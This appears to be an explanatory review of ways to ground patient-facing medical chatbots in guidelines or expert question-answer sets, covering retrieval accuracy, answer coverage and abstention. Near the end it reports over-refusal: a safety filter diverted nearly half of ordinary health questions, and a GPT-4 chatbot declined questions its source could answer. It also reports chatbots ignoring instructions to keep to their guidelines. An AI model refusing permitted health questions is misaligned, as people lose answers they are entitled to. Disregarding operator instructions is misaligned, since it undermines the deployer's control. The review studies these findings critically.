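To test the search, Lewis and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, write one question for each passage, except for boilerplate passages such as lists of committee members. They used 15% of the questions to tune BM25 and kept 7,901 for the test. A search succeeded if it returned the passage the question came from. The 81% and 99.1% are results on the test questions.

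To test the answers, the team used 70 hand-picked questions, each with a reference answer from one guideline. A language model scored the answers for faithfulness, the share of claims that the source text supports. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34.8% without retrieval and 99.5% with it. GPT-4.1 rose from 59.6% to 99.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.9% to 99.1%. Claude with an ordinary web search restricted to NICE's site scored 88.3%.

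The jump in o4-mini's faithfulness score is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that has not seen the guideline can lose marks for wording a correct answer differently or adding a true fact that the guideline omits. The low scores without retrieval therefore don't mean that most of what those models wrote was false. The comparison with web search is more informative, because a model with web search could read the same guidelines.

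Seven NHS clinicians then rated the grounded answers of two models. GPT-4.1 scored 98.7% for accuracy and o4-mini 96.6%. On average, each clinician marked one of GPT-4.1's 70 answers and three of o4-mini's as unsafe. The paper's abstract reports this as a 67% reduction in unsafe responses, but both models had the guidelines, so the figure reflects the choice of model. The clinicians did not rate any ungrounded answers, so their ratings don't measure how much retrieval improved accuracy or safety.

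Most of the unsafe answers were incomplete, for example leaving out some of the criteria for cancer screening. A faithfulness score cannot detect omissions because it checks only the claims an answer makes. The judge also made mistakes. The o4-mini answer it marked lowest, on thyroid tests, was correct. Because of the indentation in the NICE text, the judge had treated one instruction as applying only to children.

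### What the public health study found

Feldman and colleagues tested search methods on PubHealthBench, a set of 7,929 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote, each from a single passage of the government guidance. Their best method combined NV-Embed-v2 with TF-IDF, a simpler method related to BM25. It ranked the right passage first for 80% of questions, in the top five for 97% and in the top ten for 99%.

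They then gave the retrieved passages to 11 language models. Ten chose the right option for 95.6% to 99.5% of questions, while the tiny Gemma-3-1B did so for 66.4%. People with time for a quick web search had scored 88%, and GPT-4.5, the best model without retrieval, had scored 92.5%. Llama-3.3-70B scored highest, but it had also written the questions. Most models did best with three to five passages, and further passages mainly added distraction.

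Multiple-choice scores may exaggerate what the models could do for a real user, whose question wouldn't come with answer options. When a model received only one passage, accuracy was high even though that passage was the right one for at most 80% of questions. Feldman and colleagues suggest that other passages sometimes also contained the answer, or at least enough to rule out the wrong options.

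The team therefore also asked the models 760 of the questions without answer options, and supplied 15 passages with each question. An automated judge, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the answers against four criteria. The medium and large models passed on completeness and clarity about 88% to 97% of the time, but even the best model passed on faithfulness only 64% of the time.

The public health study's 64% and the NICE system's 99.5% are not directly comparable because the two studies measured different things. The NICE score was the share of claims supported by any of the supplied passages. In the public health study, a whole answer failed if it contained anything beyond the one passage the question came from. An answer that added a sensible precaution from another supplied passage would therefore pass the NICE test but fail the public health one. The 64% mostly reflects answers that went beyond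 the source passage. This is still a fault, because extra advice gives a worried reader more to misunderstand, and it got worse when the right passage came further down the list.

Two experts marked 100 of the same answers, so the team could check the judge against people. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

| Criterion | Expert with expert | Judge with each expert |
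|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 and 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 and 0.71 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 and 0.61 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 and 0.17 |

The judge agreed with the experts on faithfulness about as well as they agreed with each other. On factual consistency (whether an answer reports the guidance accurately and keeps its meaning), the judge's agreement with the experts was little better than chance, and the experts agreed with each other only moderately. A patient would care about factual consistency most, and these results are a reason to be wary of any study that relies on an automated judge to determine whether health answers are right.

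### Why the recall figures flatter

Recall at k is the share of questions for which the right passage is among the first k results. The NICE system's recall at 10 is 99.1%. Both British studies measured recall with questions that a language model generated from the passage to be found. Such questions tend to reuse the passage's words. For example, the NICE passage on blood clots begins "Consider catheter-directed thrombolytic therapy for people with symptomatic iliofemoral DVT", and its example question repeats nearly all of that. A patient would be more likely to ask whether doctors can dissolve the clot in their leg.

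Generated questions are also complete and specific, and the corpus always contains the answer. Lewis and colleagues noticed that most of their search failures came from vague questions. Real users often ask vague questions, so we should expect more failures in practice.

The best direct measurement comes from outside medicine. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 generated questions with 322 from students, for a chatbot at a Warsaw university. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8, with some students writing just "Timetable?". Depending on the configuration, the system put the right source in its top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions but only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. The student figures exclude the 49% of student questions that the team could not match to any single page.

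Always returning the five most popular pages, regardless of the student's question, would have scored 54.5%, matching the best search method. Testing on generated questions also misled the developers about design, because adding BM25 to the embedding search improved results on those questions but not on the real ones. University timetables are very different from medicine, so the drop may not be the same size for clinical guidelines.

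Generated questions can make a search look either better or worse than it is. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a working system where the real questions were short keyword phrases that BM25 matched directly to the right article. The generated questions used a broader vocabulary and shared fewer words with the articles, so BM25 looked worse in testing than it was in use. The bias evidently depends on how the developer generates the questions. Marking only one passage as right can also lower measured recall, because a search that finds an equally good passage elsewhere gets no credit.

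For medical guidelines, though, the evidence suggests that the public health study overstates how well retrieval works. Vach and colleagues had two radiologists write 85 questions about the German guidelines, and gave four language models the top five retrieved passages for each. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 70.6% correctly. The four models gave 50 wrong answers in total, and the team traced 40 of them to retrieval, including cases where the search mixed up two similar operations on the neck artery or the parser made a table unreadable. NV-Embed-v2 averages 31 out of 100 on a standard ranking score in *R2MED* (2025), which uses medical questions that require reasoning, against 88 on the public health questions.

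### Reading whole guidelines

Some language models can now read hundreds of pages at once, so a developer can supply entire guidelines instead of passages. Google's research system AMIE, which plans a patient's care over several visits, works this way. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, gave it 627 documents, most of them from NICE and the rest from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. The documents totaled 10.5 million tokens, but the underlying model, Gemini, could take in at most 2 million.

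AMIE therefore still searches, but only to find documents. A model summarizes each guideline in advance, covering the relevant patients, conditions and treatments, and the system computes embeddings from the titles and summaries. For each case, AMIE writes up to five search queries and loads the best-matching guidelines, up to 256,000 tokens, or about six documents on average. It then drafts four care plans, merges them into one, and cites a guideline for each recommendation. AMIE had up to a minute to do all this.

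Liévin and colleagues chose this design because errors in a passage pipeline build up from step to step, and because splitting a document always loses information. An unsplit document keeps a table with its headings, and an exception on page 30 with the rule on page 4. The design also suits patients with several illnesses, who need advice from more than one guideline.

In the main test, actors played patients in 100 invented cases of three visits each, and consulted both AMIE and one of 21 primary care doctors by text chat. Specialists who did not know which plans were AMIE's judged its overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the doctors. By the third visit, AMIE's treatments followed the guidelines in 97% of cases and the doctors' in 79%. The doctors could look up the same guidelines, but these were British and the doctors worked in Canada and India. The comparison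 also does not show that whole guidelines work better than passages, because the test did not include a version of AMIE that used passages.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested seven Gemini models, with different kinds of help, on 3,200 patient cases they wrote from BMJ Best Practice. Every model followed the guidance more closely when given a condensed version of the relevant section of the right document than when given the whole document. The strongest model's answers were acceptable in 96.2% of cases with the condensed section, compared with 83.1% with no guidance. A full guideline covers many kinds of patient, and rules meant for other patients sometimes distracted the models.

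In those tests, the researchers had picked the right document themselves. When the strongest model had to choose up to five documents from a list of 354 titles, it included the right one in 97.3% of cases about treatment, where the patient's condition was usually known, but in only 56.1% of cases about diagnosis. Many people who consult a chatbot have symptoms but no diagnosis, and a title such as "Pulmonary embolism" is much harder to pick for someone who reports only breathlessness than for a patient known to have the condition.

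Choosing the wrong document can be worse than choosing none. Bergamaschi and colleagues also gave the models outdated editions of guidelines, in cases where the advice had since changed, and all seven did worse than they had with no guideline.

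## How expert-written question-answer sets are used

A system that uses a question-answer set mainly has to recognise which stored question matches the new one, because an expert has already written the answer, as Patient.info's clinicians did for lisinopril and ibuprofen. A system that uses guidelines has to find a passage and then turn it into an answer. Developers also use question-answer sets to train and score models. A company that describes its chatbot as "built on doctors' answers" could mean any of these uses, and patients get very different things from each.

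### What each use needs from the experts

When a system retrieves its answers from the set, the patient reads the expert's answer or a model's rewriting of it. A bad answer can do harm every time the system returns it, so each answer has to be right for everyone who might receive it, including people the expert didn't have in mind, and someone has to revise it when medical advice changes.

In training, the developer adjusts a model until its replies resemble the doctors'. The model then runs without the question-answer pairs. Training takes a lot of text but tolerates some bad answers, because each one has only a slight effect. Large sets therefore tend to come from websites where doctors answer the public. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) used three such sets in the retrieval experiments in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*: 112,165 patient queries with doctors' replies from HealthCareMagic,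 more than 51,000 from Reddit's AskDocs forum, and 7,321 from iCliniq. The survey *Biomedical Question Answering* (2021) warns developers to check the quality of answers from online communities carefully. Even training on verified answers does not ground a model, because it still answers from memory and cannot show which doctor's reply, if any, a sentence is based on.

A test set needs clear questions and a definition of what a good answer must contain. Many sets don't meet this standard. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician read samples from four widely used medical sets and found many questions that were ambiguous, badly formed or impossible to answer because an image or unit was missing.

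Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, took much more care. They work for K Health, a company whose doctors talk to patients by text. Medical professionals read about 26,000 questions from these conversations and kept 1,212 that made sense without the patient's history. Six doctors wrote answers to 201 of them, and another doctor reviewed the answers. Six more doctors split the answers into 1,589 separate statements and marked 892 as "must have", meaning that the patient needs to be told. A model's score for comprehensiveness is:

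must-have statements that its answer includes / all must-have statements

A separate score counts the statements that the answer contradicts. A model can lose marks for leaving out a warning even if everything it writes is true. The faithfulness score in the NICE study could not detect such omissions. The best model at the time covered 67.7% of the must-have statements. Other researchers have since reused the set. For example, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) used 100 of its questions.

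If a model has trained on a question-answer set, or can look up the pairs while it answers, a high score on that set may only show that it can repeat the experts' answers.

### MedQuAD and question entailment

Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman built MedQuAD, one of the best-known question-answer sets, at the US National Library of Medicine and described it in *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (2019). It has 47,457 pairs from 12 health websites, nearly all run by the National Institutes of Health. The pages already had standard headings, so software, rather than doctors, made the pairs by turning each heading into a question and using the text below it as the answer. For example, the causes section of a page about acromegaly, a hormone disorder, became the answer to "What causes Acromegaly?" The software used 37 types of question: 16 for diseases, 20 for drugs and one for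 everything else.

This method produced a large set with little effort, but the questions don't sound like ones patients would ask. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses MedQuAD in place of questions from Reddit, on the grounds that the topics are similar. The topics may be similar, but the wording is not. One real question in Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman's paper, for example, comes from a 75-year-old who has had "tennitis" since their mid-fifties and wants the latest news on it.

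To connect that message with the stored question "What is the latest research on Tinnitus?", they used a relation called question entailment. Question A entails question B if every answer to B also answers A, at least in part. Entailment depends on the answers rather than the wording, and it can hold in only one direction. Any summary of the latest tinnitus research answers the 75-year-old's question, but an answer written for a 75-year-old may not suit a 30-year-old.

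Their system began with a keyword search, which picked up to 100 candidate questions. The team had stored synonyms with each question, so a search for "wry neck" could find torticollis. A classifier then judged whether the patient's question entailed each candidate. This was a small statistical model that looked at how many words the two questions shared, how their lengths compared, and whether both asked about the same kind of thing, such as treatment. The system dropped the candidates that failed and ranked the rest by:

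score = 0.5 · (search score / highest search score) + 0.5 · (entailment score / highest entailment score)

It then returned the answers word for word, in that order.

The classifier was right on 73.2% of 850 question pairs, each made up of a patient's message and a question from a website. Answering "no" to every pair would have scored 52.4%. The classifier had scored 98.6% on questions written by family doctors, the kind it was trained on, so much of its accuracy did not carry over to the way patients write.

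The team tested the whole system on 104 questions that the public had sent to the Library. A doctor rated the top answer as correct and complete for 11.5% of them, and as at least partly correct for 25%. These rates are low, but the system's average score of 0.827 on a scale from 0 to 3 beat the 0.637 of the best entrant in a 2017 competition on the same questions, where entrants could use much larger collections, including the whole web. For 54% of questions, at least one of the top ten answers was partly correct or better, so the system often found a useful answer but ranked it too low. Many of the wrong answers were of the right type but about the wrong subject, such as the treatment for a different disease.

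### Similar wording, different answers

Suppose a store contains the question "Can I take ibuprofen?" with the answer that most adults can, for a few days, at the dose on the packet. A simple way to measure how similar a new question is would be to divide the number of words the two questions share by the number of different words in both together:

| New question | Similarity | Does the stored answer fit? |
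|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen while pregnant? | 4/6 = 0.67 | No |
| Can I take ibuprofen for a sore back? | 4/8 = 0.50 | Usually |
| Is Advil OK for a sore back? | 0/11 = 0 | Usually |

The pregnant patient's question scores highest, but the stored answer is dangerous for her. Doctors generally advise against ibuprofen in pregnancy, especially from about 20 weeks, when it can harm the baby's kidneys. Raising the threshold for a match would not help, because any threshold high enough to reject her question would also reject the two questions that the answer fits.

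Embeddings can recognise that Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, but they have the same weakness. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that adding a condition to a question can change the answer while hardly changing the embedding. Even adding "no" may barely change it. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared three embedding models on short medical phrases. One adapted to medical text gave "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, while a general-purpose one gave them 0.56.

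The entailment test handles the ibuprofen case correctly in principle, because "most adults can" doesn't answer the pregnant patient's question. In practice, the method depends on ignoring details that don't matter. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman want a request for cold medicines for a 30-year-old woman to match a general question about cold medicines. The system therefore needs enough medical knowledge to ignore her age but not a pregnancy.

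For *Effective Transfer Learning for Identifying Similar Questions* (McCreery, Katariya and colleagues, 2020), doctors rewrote each of 1,524 real patient questions in different words with the same intent. For each one, they also wrote a related question that used similar keywords but for which the original answer would be wrong or irrelevant. A second doctor, who judged the pairs without knowing the intended labels, agreed with the first on 87.6% of them, so a model can't be expected to get every hard case right. The best model reached 84.5% after training on 1.6 million questions from a medical website to match questions with answers.

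The same team ran a live service that matched people's questions about COVID-19 to a few hundred published answers. It returned an answer only if the user's question also shared important keywords with the published question, and it showed each answer's source and the date it was last updated. Users could chat with a medical professional for free, so a missed match did little harm and the team could set strict matching rules.

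Today's language models are probably better at matching new questions to stored answers. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Apple that looks for a vetted stored answer before using a language model to write one. When a new question falls just short of the similarity threshold, a second model checks whether the stored answer would do. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human judgements on 99 of 100 such borderline pairs, though these were general questions, such as whether a dog can have honey, rather than near misses that doctors had designed to be hard. Matches above the threshold go to the user without this check, so a question that adds "while pregnant" could be similar enough to a stored question to get an answer that ignores the pregnancy. A health service would therefore do better to check every match.

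*Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes another check. The system searches its documents for the new question and rejects the stored answer if too few of the answer's words appear in the text it finds. That should catch an answer about the wrong drug, but it may miss one that says "take" where the documents say "do not take", since the words are nearly the same. The paper also recommends reporting wrong stored answers as a share of all questions, not only as a share of matches. If a tenth of questions find a match and 5% of those matches are wrong, then one question in 200 gets a wrong stored answer.

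None of these checks helps when the patient leaves out a crucial fact, which Draelos and colleagues describe as common. If a pregnant woman types only "Can I take ibuprofen?", her question matches the stored one perfectly, but she gets the wrong advice. To prevent this, either the expert has to write exceptions such as pregnancy into the answer, or the system has to ask about them before it replies.

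### Returning the expert's words unchanged

Once the system finds a match, it can show the stored answer verbatim or have a model rewrite it. If the answer is shown verbatim, a dose cannot change and "avoid" cannot become the weaker "be careful with", so the clinician's approval still applies.

A model told to copy text can make mistakes, because it generates the copy word by word, like anything else it writes. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) avoid this by numbering the lines of a document and having the model reply only with line numbers, which ordinary software then uses to print the lines. They developed the method for hospital guidelines, but it would work equally well on a long stored answer.

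Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper rated the results for 96 questions about acute care. The method quotes exactly, so it cannot invent text, and the clinicians found no major omissions. But four answers were irrelevant to the question, 8% had minor omissions, and 29% included material that the question didn't call for. Long documents made the excess much worse. On NICE guidelines, the lines that GPT-5-mini chose averaged 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28. When the team asked a model for the smallest safe set of sentences, the answers became shorter, but 17% had a major omission. Exact quotation therefore doesn't settle how much to quote, and omissions can matter as much as errors.

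Returning an expert's answer word for word does not protect against a bad match, an outdated answer or a mistake by the expert. The exact wording may make such errors more convincing, because a doctor wrote the text and it reads that way. The answers may also be hard to use because of their length. According to *MedLM* (2024), those in MedQuAD range from 50 words to more than 4,000.

A language model can shorten, simplify or translate a stored answer. For *MedScore* (2025), researchers told a model to make 300 answers by verified doctors on Reddit easier for patients to understand without adding diagnoses or treatments. A model may not always follow such an instruction, so for doses and warnings I expect most services would do better to print the original text, with any simplified version beside it.

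### CataractBot: a store that grows

CataractBot is a hospital chatbot for people having cataract surgery. Doctors check its answers and add to its store of information as they go. Microsoft Research and Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore built it and tried it with 49 patients and relatives and six staff (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024, *CataractBot*). People send questions on WhatsApp in any of five languages. The store began as 12 hospital documents, including treatment guidelines, consent forms and lists of common questions (Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram, 2024, *HEALTH-PARIKSHA*).

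GPT-4 drafts an answer from the three most relevant passages, and the patient receives it within about ten seconds, marked as unverified. The operating doctor then sees the question and the draft, and taps a button to say whether the draft is accurate and complete. If it isn't, the doctor types a correction, and the model merges this into a new answer for the patient. The doctor does not see the merged version. Hospital coordinators do the same for questions on topics such as appointments and insurance. Later, a senior surgeon decides which of the checked question-answer pairs to add to the store and edits them where necessary. The model is instructed to prioritize these newer pairs over the original documents when it drafts later answers.

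Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...*, report on 24 weeks of use, in which 318 patients and relatives sent 1,992 messages:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Drafts that staff approved as accurate and complete | 76% of 1,797 |
| Drafts that staff marked as not accurate and complete | 18% |
| Medical drafts approved | 84.5% |
| Average wait for the check | 2 hours 40 minutes |
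| Pairs the senior surgeon added to the store | 205 of the 290 reviewed |
| Added pairs that the surgeon edited first | 104 |
| Drafts approved, first four weeks | 65.6% |
| Drafts approved, last four weeks | 84.6% |

Nearly half of the rejected drafts said "I don't know", so the chatbot more often lacked information than gave a wrong answer. The researchers found invented content in only five answers. Approval rose by 19 percentage points as the store grew. The new pairs plausibly caused much of the rise, since the most common correction was to add information that the chatbot lacked. But the study had no comparison group using a fixed store, so the rise could also reflect a change in the mix of questions over the six months, or doctors becoming quicker to tap "yes".

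Approval also depended on which doctor reviewed the answer. The chatbot told one patient to wait 10 days after surgery before washing their hair, and a doctor approved this. Another doctor corrected the same advice to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added the correction to the store. After that, the chatbot sometimes said 10 days, sometimes two weeks and sometimes "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to match their own preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate section of the store. This would stop a patient from getting contradictory answers, but patients of different doctors would still get different advice. A guideline committee would have had to agree on one recommendation before publishing it.

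Gumma and colleagues later used 749 of the approved pairs to compare 24 models. They kept only questions where a doctor had approved GPT-4's draft without changes, which leaves out the questions GPT-4 got wrong. It also makes GPT-4's answers the standard, so the team expected GPT-4 to do well. Approved pairs can therefore bias a test even if they work well as stored answers.

### What pairs cost to write and maintain

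The 201 answers in K-QA took about 400 hours to write and cost about $26,000, or about two hours and $130 each. Splitting them into statements and marking the essential ones cost another $3,500. At the same rate, writing 10,000 answers would take roughly 20,000 hours and cost roughly $1.3 million.

Requiring experts to agree also takes time. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers in India that sent nurses the questions it could not answer. At least three nurses had to agree before the chatbot sent the health worker a consensus answer. They agreed on only 19 questions, and health workers waited 59 hours on average for those answers.

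Clinicians should need less time to check a model's drafts than to write answers themselves. K-QA gives some idea of the saving. GPT-4 proposed how to split the answers into statements, and doctors then changed, removed or added about 7% of them. The work took 30 hours, or just over a minute per statement. Checking a complete medical answer would take longer, because the reviewer also has to notice what is missing.

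Several recent projects draft question-answer pairs from guidelines. In *Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs* (2025), a model takes a statement from a guideline, invents five patients and writes a question about each that the statement answers. The answer keeps the guideline committee's wording. However, the model may invent a patient to whom the statement doesn't apply, perhaps because of an exception elsewhere in the guideline. Ive and colleagues made 500 questions from NICE guidelines in a similar way, and experts reviewed them all.

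In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a model drafted questions from European heart guidelines, and software checked them for duplicates, wrong numbers and clues that gave away the answer. An internist with more than ten years' experience approved only 20 of the first 32. The set eventually reached 160 approved questions. Developers can work faster and on a larger scale when the question-answer pairs are for training. The pipeline in *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) gives a model one whole guideline at a time and asks for ten multiple-choice questions based strictly on it.

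All of these projects made test questions or training data. A set of stored answers for patients would need stricter review, because an error may reach a patient rather than only distort a test score. Reviewers may also accept a draft too readily because it reads well, and nobody knows how closely CataractBot's doctors read before they tapped "yes".

Pairs drafted from guidelines are easier to maintain. If the developer records which statement each pair came from, software can list the pairs that need checking whenever the committee revises that statement. Developers get no such warning when a doctor's free-form answer, which may draw on several sources and on experience, goes out of date. MedQuAD keeps the web address of every answer, so a developer could compare each one with the current page. But its copies of the answers date from January 2019 or earlier, and researchers were still using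 them as reference answers in 2026.

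## How much of what people ask each source covers

Coverage is the share of people's questions that a source answers. To measure it, someone has to collect real questions and look for the answers in the source itself. Developers can't infer coverage from how often their system replies, because the system may decline a question when its search misses the relevant passage, or have its language model answer from its training when the source contains no answer.

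### Why question-answer sets run out

Expert-written answers cost about $130 each in K-QA, so most developers can afford hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand. The number of possible questions grows much faster because patients combine drugs and conditions. One question about each of 200 common drugs requires 200 entries. Adding a question about every pair of those drugs requires another 19,900, which would cost about $2.6 million and still not cover combinations of five drugs or drug pairs taken during pregnancy.

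*What Provider Frequently Asked Questions Miss* (Baek and Kim, 2026) compared 88 question-answer pairs about ADHD (attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder) from official Korean websites with 4,988 questions from a public question-and-answer site. An embedding model scored how similar each public question was to the closest official one. By this measure, the official set covered 52% of the public questions. Just 18 of the 88 pairs accounted for most of the matches, so many of the others apparently answer questions that few people ask. The uncovered questions included ones about support at school, access to treatment, and other conditions alongside ADHD.

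The 52% is a rough figure because the embedding model, though the best of three, scored only 0.45 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 when a system finds every true match and makes no false ones. Real coverage could well be lower, since a similar question may need a different answer, as the question about ibuprofen in pregnancy does.

Coverage also depends on who is asking. Rosa, a Norwegian chatbot about hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, returns only answers written by genetic counsellors and geneticists. When healthy people at risk used it, it had no match for 9.7% of their questions. *Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot* (Siglen, Vetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that this share rose to 13.3% when newly diagnosed cancer patients asked it 1,140 questions. Many of them wanted to know about prognosis, treatment or surgery, which Rosa was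 not designed to cover. Among the questions Rosa did answer, the share that got an answer to a different question rose from 1.8% to 7.5%, so gaps in a set can produce wrong answers as well as missing ones.

Two chatbots from before ChatGPT had very different coverage, although both kept to a narrow topic. Dina, for women with diabetes in pregnancy, answered 88.5% of 2,838 questions, according to *Quantitative User Data From a Chatbot Developed for Women With Gestational Diabetes*. Bablibot took questions about vaccination from parents and other caregivers in Pakistan. *Development and feasibility testing of an artificially intelligent chatbot* reports that its accuracy averaged 99.3%, but that it gave a stock reply 63% of the time. The accuracy figure alone would not show that Bablibot left most questions unanswered.

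### What guidelines leave out

A large guideline corpus contains far more text than any hand-made set, but guideline committees mostly have doctors' questions in mind. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, checked how well such text fits what patients want to know. They asked German patient organisations for the 20 most important questions about each of four connective tissue diseases, which are autoimmune illnesses that can affect the joints, skin and internal organs. Two raters then looked for the answers in the recommendations of EULAR, the European rheumatology association:

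| Disease | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sjögren disease | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Lupus | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Systemic sclerosis | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| All 60 questions | 15 (25%) | 16 (27%) | 29 (48%) |

For the fourth disease, myositis, EULAR had no current guideline at all.

The recommendations were weakest on questions about family planning, mental health and the effect of the disease on daily life. They fully addressed none of these questions, and for lupus and systemic sclerosis they didn't address any of them even partly. They also left unaddressed at least two-thirds of the questions about understanding the disease and how doctors diagnose it. This is unsurprising, since the rheumatologists who use the guidelines already understand the disease. Kremer and colleagues don't regard the gaps as a fault in the guidelines, which exist to guide treatment.

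The organisations chose the questions they thought most important, which may not be the ones patients most often ask a chatbot. EULAR's recommendations are also fairly short, and a longer national guideline might cover more. Still, the comparison counts against grounding a patient chatbot in guidelines alone, because ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 80 questions without being given any guideline, and rheumatologists mostly rated the answers medically correct.

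*Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten chatbots used by patients in Germany. Each was built on GPT-4o and limited to the German guideline for one rheumatic disease. Over five months, people asked 6,291 questions, and the chatbots declined 263 (4.2%). A rheumatologist found that the guideline could have answered 45 of those 263. Taken at face value, the guidelines covered more than 95% of what people asked, which seems to contradict the results above.

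The chatbots' low refusal rate is a poor measure of how much the guidelines cover, because the chatbots sometimes answered from the model's training despite instructions to keep to the guidelines. An automated judge found 45% of the answers fully supported by the retrieved guideline passages, 44% partly supported and 11% unsupported. The judge agreed only weakly with a rheumatologist on this, so the percentages are uncertain, but they make it unlikely that the guidelines alone could have answered nearly every question. Many of the answers that came from the model's training were clinically sound.

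Guidelines also cover combinations of illnesses poorly. *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* examined 2,509 recommendations from 18 guidelines on diseases common in people with several conditions. Even in these guidelines, 72% of the recommendations dealt with a single disease. A system can retrieve the heart failure and arthritis guidelines for a patient who has both diseases, but the model must then reconcile advice that no committee considered together.

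### Vetted text, Google search or no source

If the source lacks an answer, the system can abstain, look elsewhere or let the model answer from its training. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, compared these options for cancer questions in Japanese. Their vetted source was the public information website of Japan's National Cancer Center, which doctors and other medical professionals write and review. For both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, they built one chatbot that searched this site, one that searched Google and one with no source.

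The team asked every chatbot the same 62 questions and told it to say when it did not know the answer. The vetted site covered 31 of these. The other 31, which the team confirmed the site did not cover, came from concerns that people had posted on Yahoo! Answers. A clinician then classified the replies and consulted a more experienced physician about doubtful ones. A reply counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names, unsupported claims or incorrect information that could cause medical harm.

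| Source and model | Covered questions answered (of 31) | Of these, hallucinated | Uncovered questions answered (of 31) | Of these, hallucinated | Hallucinations as a share of all 62 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted site, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Vetted site, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 0 | – | 3% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 | 13% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 | 23% |
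| None, GPT-4 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 | 37% |
| None, GPT-3.5 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 | 40% |

The vetted chatbots abstained on every uncovered question. The Google chatbots answered 52% of them with GPT-4 and 71% with GPT-3.5, and the chatbots without a source answered them all. Google search seems to have helped mainly by making the models answer less often. When the Google chatbots did answer an uncovered question, they hallucinated 38% of the time with GPT-4 and 50% with GPT-3.5, compared with 35% and 32% without a source. The samples are too small to show that Google search made the answers worse, but there is no sign that it made them better. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both Google chatbots and GPT-4 without a source recommended turkey tail, although there is no good evidence for this.

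The GPT-4 chatbot with the vetted source never hallucinated, but it declined 9 of the 31 questions that its source could answer. Nishisako and colleagues suspect errors in the search or the database. But the GPT-3.5 version used the same database and declined only one, so GPT-4 was probably more cautious. The GPT-3.5 version gave six more answers without hallucinations than the GPT-4 version, and two with them.

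A refusal can also be more useful if it tells the person where else to ask. When asked for a hospital in Sapporo that treats bile duct cancer, the vetted GPT-3.5 chatbot had no such information but suggested a cancer consultation centre whose staff could help. The chatbots that had no source to draw on gave names of hospitals, including one that does not exist.

The team tested these models in 2024, and current base models would probably hallucinate on far fewer than 37% of such questions. The experiment also can't measure what share of people's questions the vetted site covers, because the team deliberately chose half the questions from those the site covers and half from those it doesn't.

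Newer models still don't abstain reliably. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) altered 100 multiple-choice medical questions by removing either the correct answer or the information needed to find it. It then added an option for "none of these" or "not enough information" and told the model about it. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 92 of the original questions correctly. In the two altered versions, it chose the added option 82 and 80 times, and confidently picked a wrong answer the rest of the time.

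A grounded system could also fail to answer a question that its source covers if a safety filter intercepts the question first. When Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5, its safety filters diverted 48.6% of 500 ordinary health questions to a fallback before the model answered, according to *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*. They diverted 32 of the 36 questions about cancer.

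### A wrong answer or no answer

An invented example makes it easier to see what a developer gains and loses by abstaining. Suppose a narrow question-answer set covers 30% of patients' questions and the system answers those with 98% accuracy. A guideline corpus covers 70%, with 88% accuracy. The base model answers anything, with 80% accuracy. Out of 100 questions:

| System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
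|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow set, otherwise abstains | 29.4 | 0.6 | 70 |
| Guidelines, otherwise abstains | 61.6 | 8.4 | 30 |
| Narrow set, otherwise base model | 85.4 | 14.6 | 0 |
| Guidelines, otherwise base model | 85.6 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Base model alone | 80 | 20 | 0 |

If the system abstains on questions its source doesn't cover, using the guidelines produces about twice as many right answers as using the narrow question-answer set, and 14 times as many wrong ones. The two sources perform almost equally if the base model answers the uncovered questions instead.

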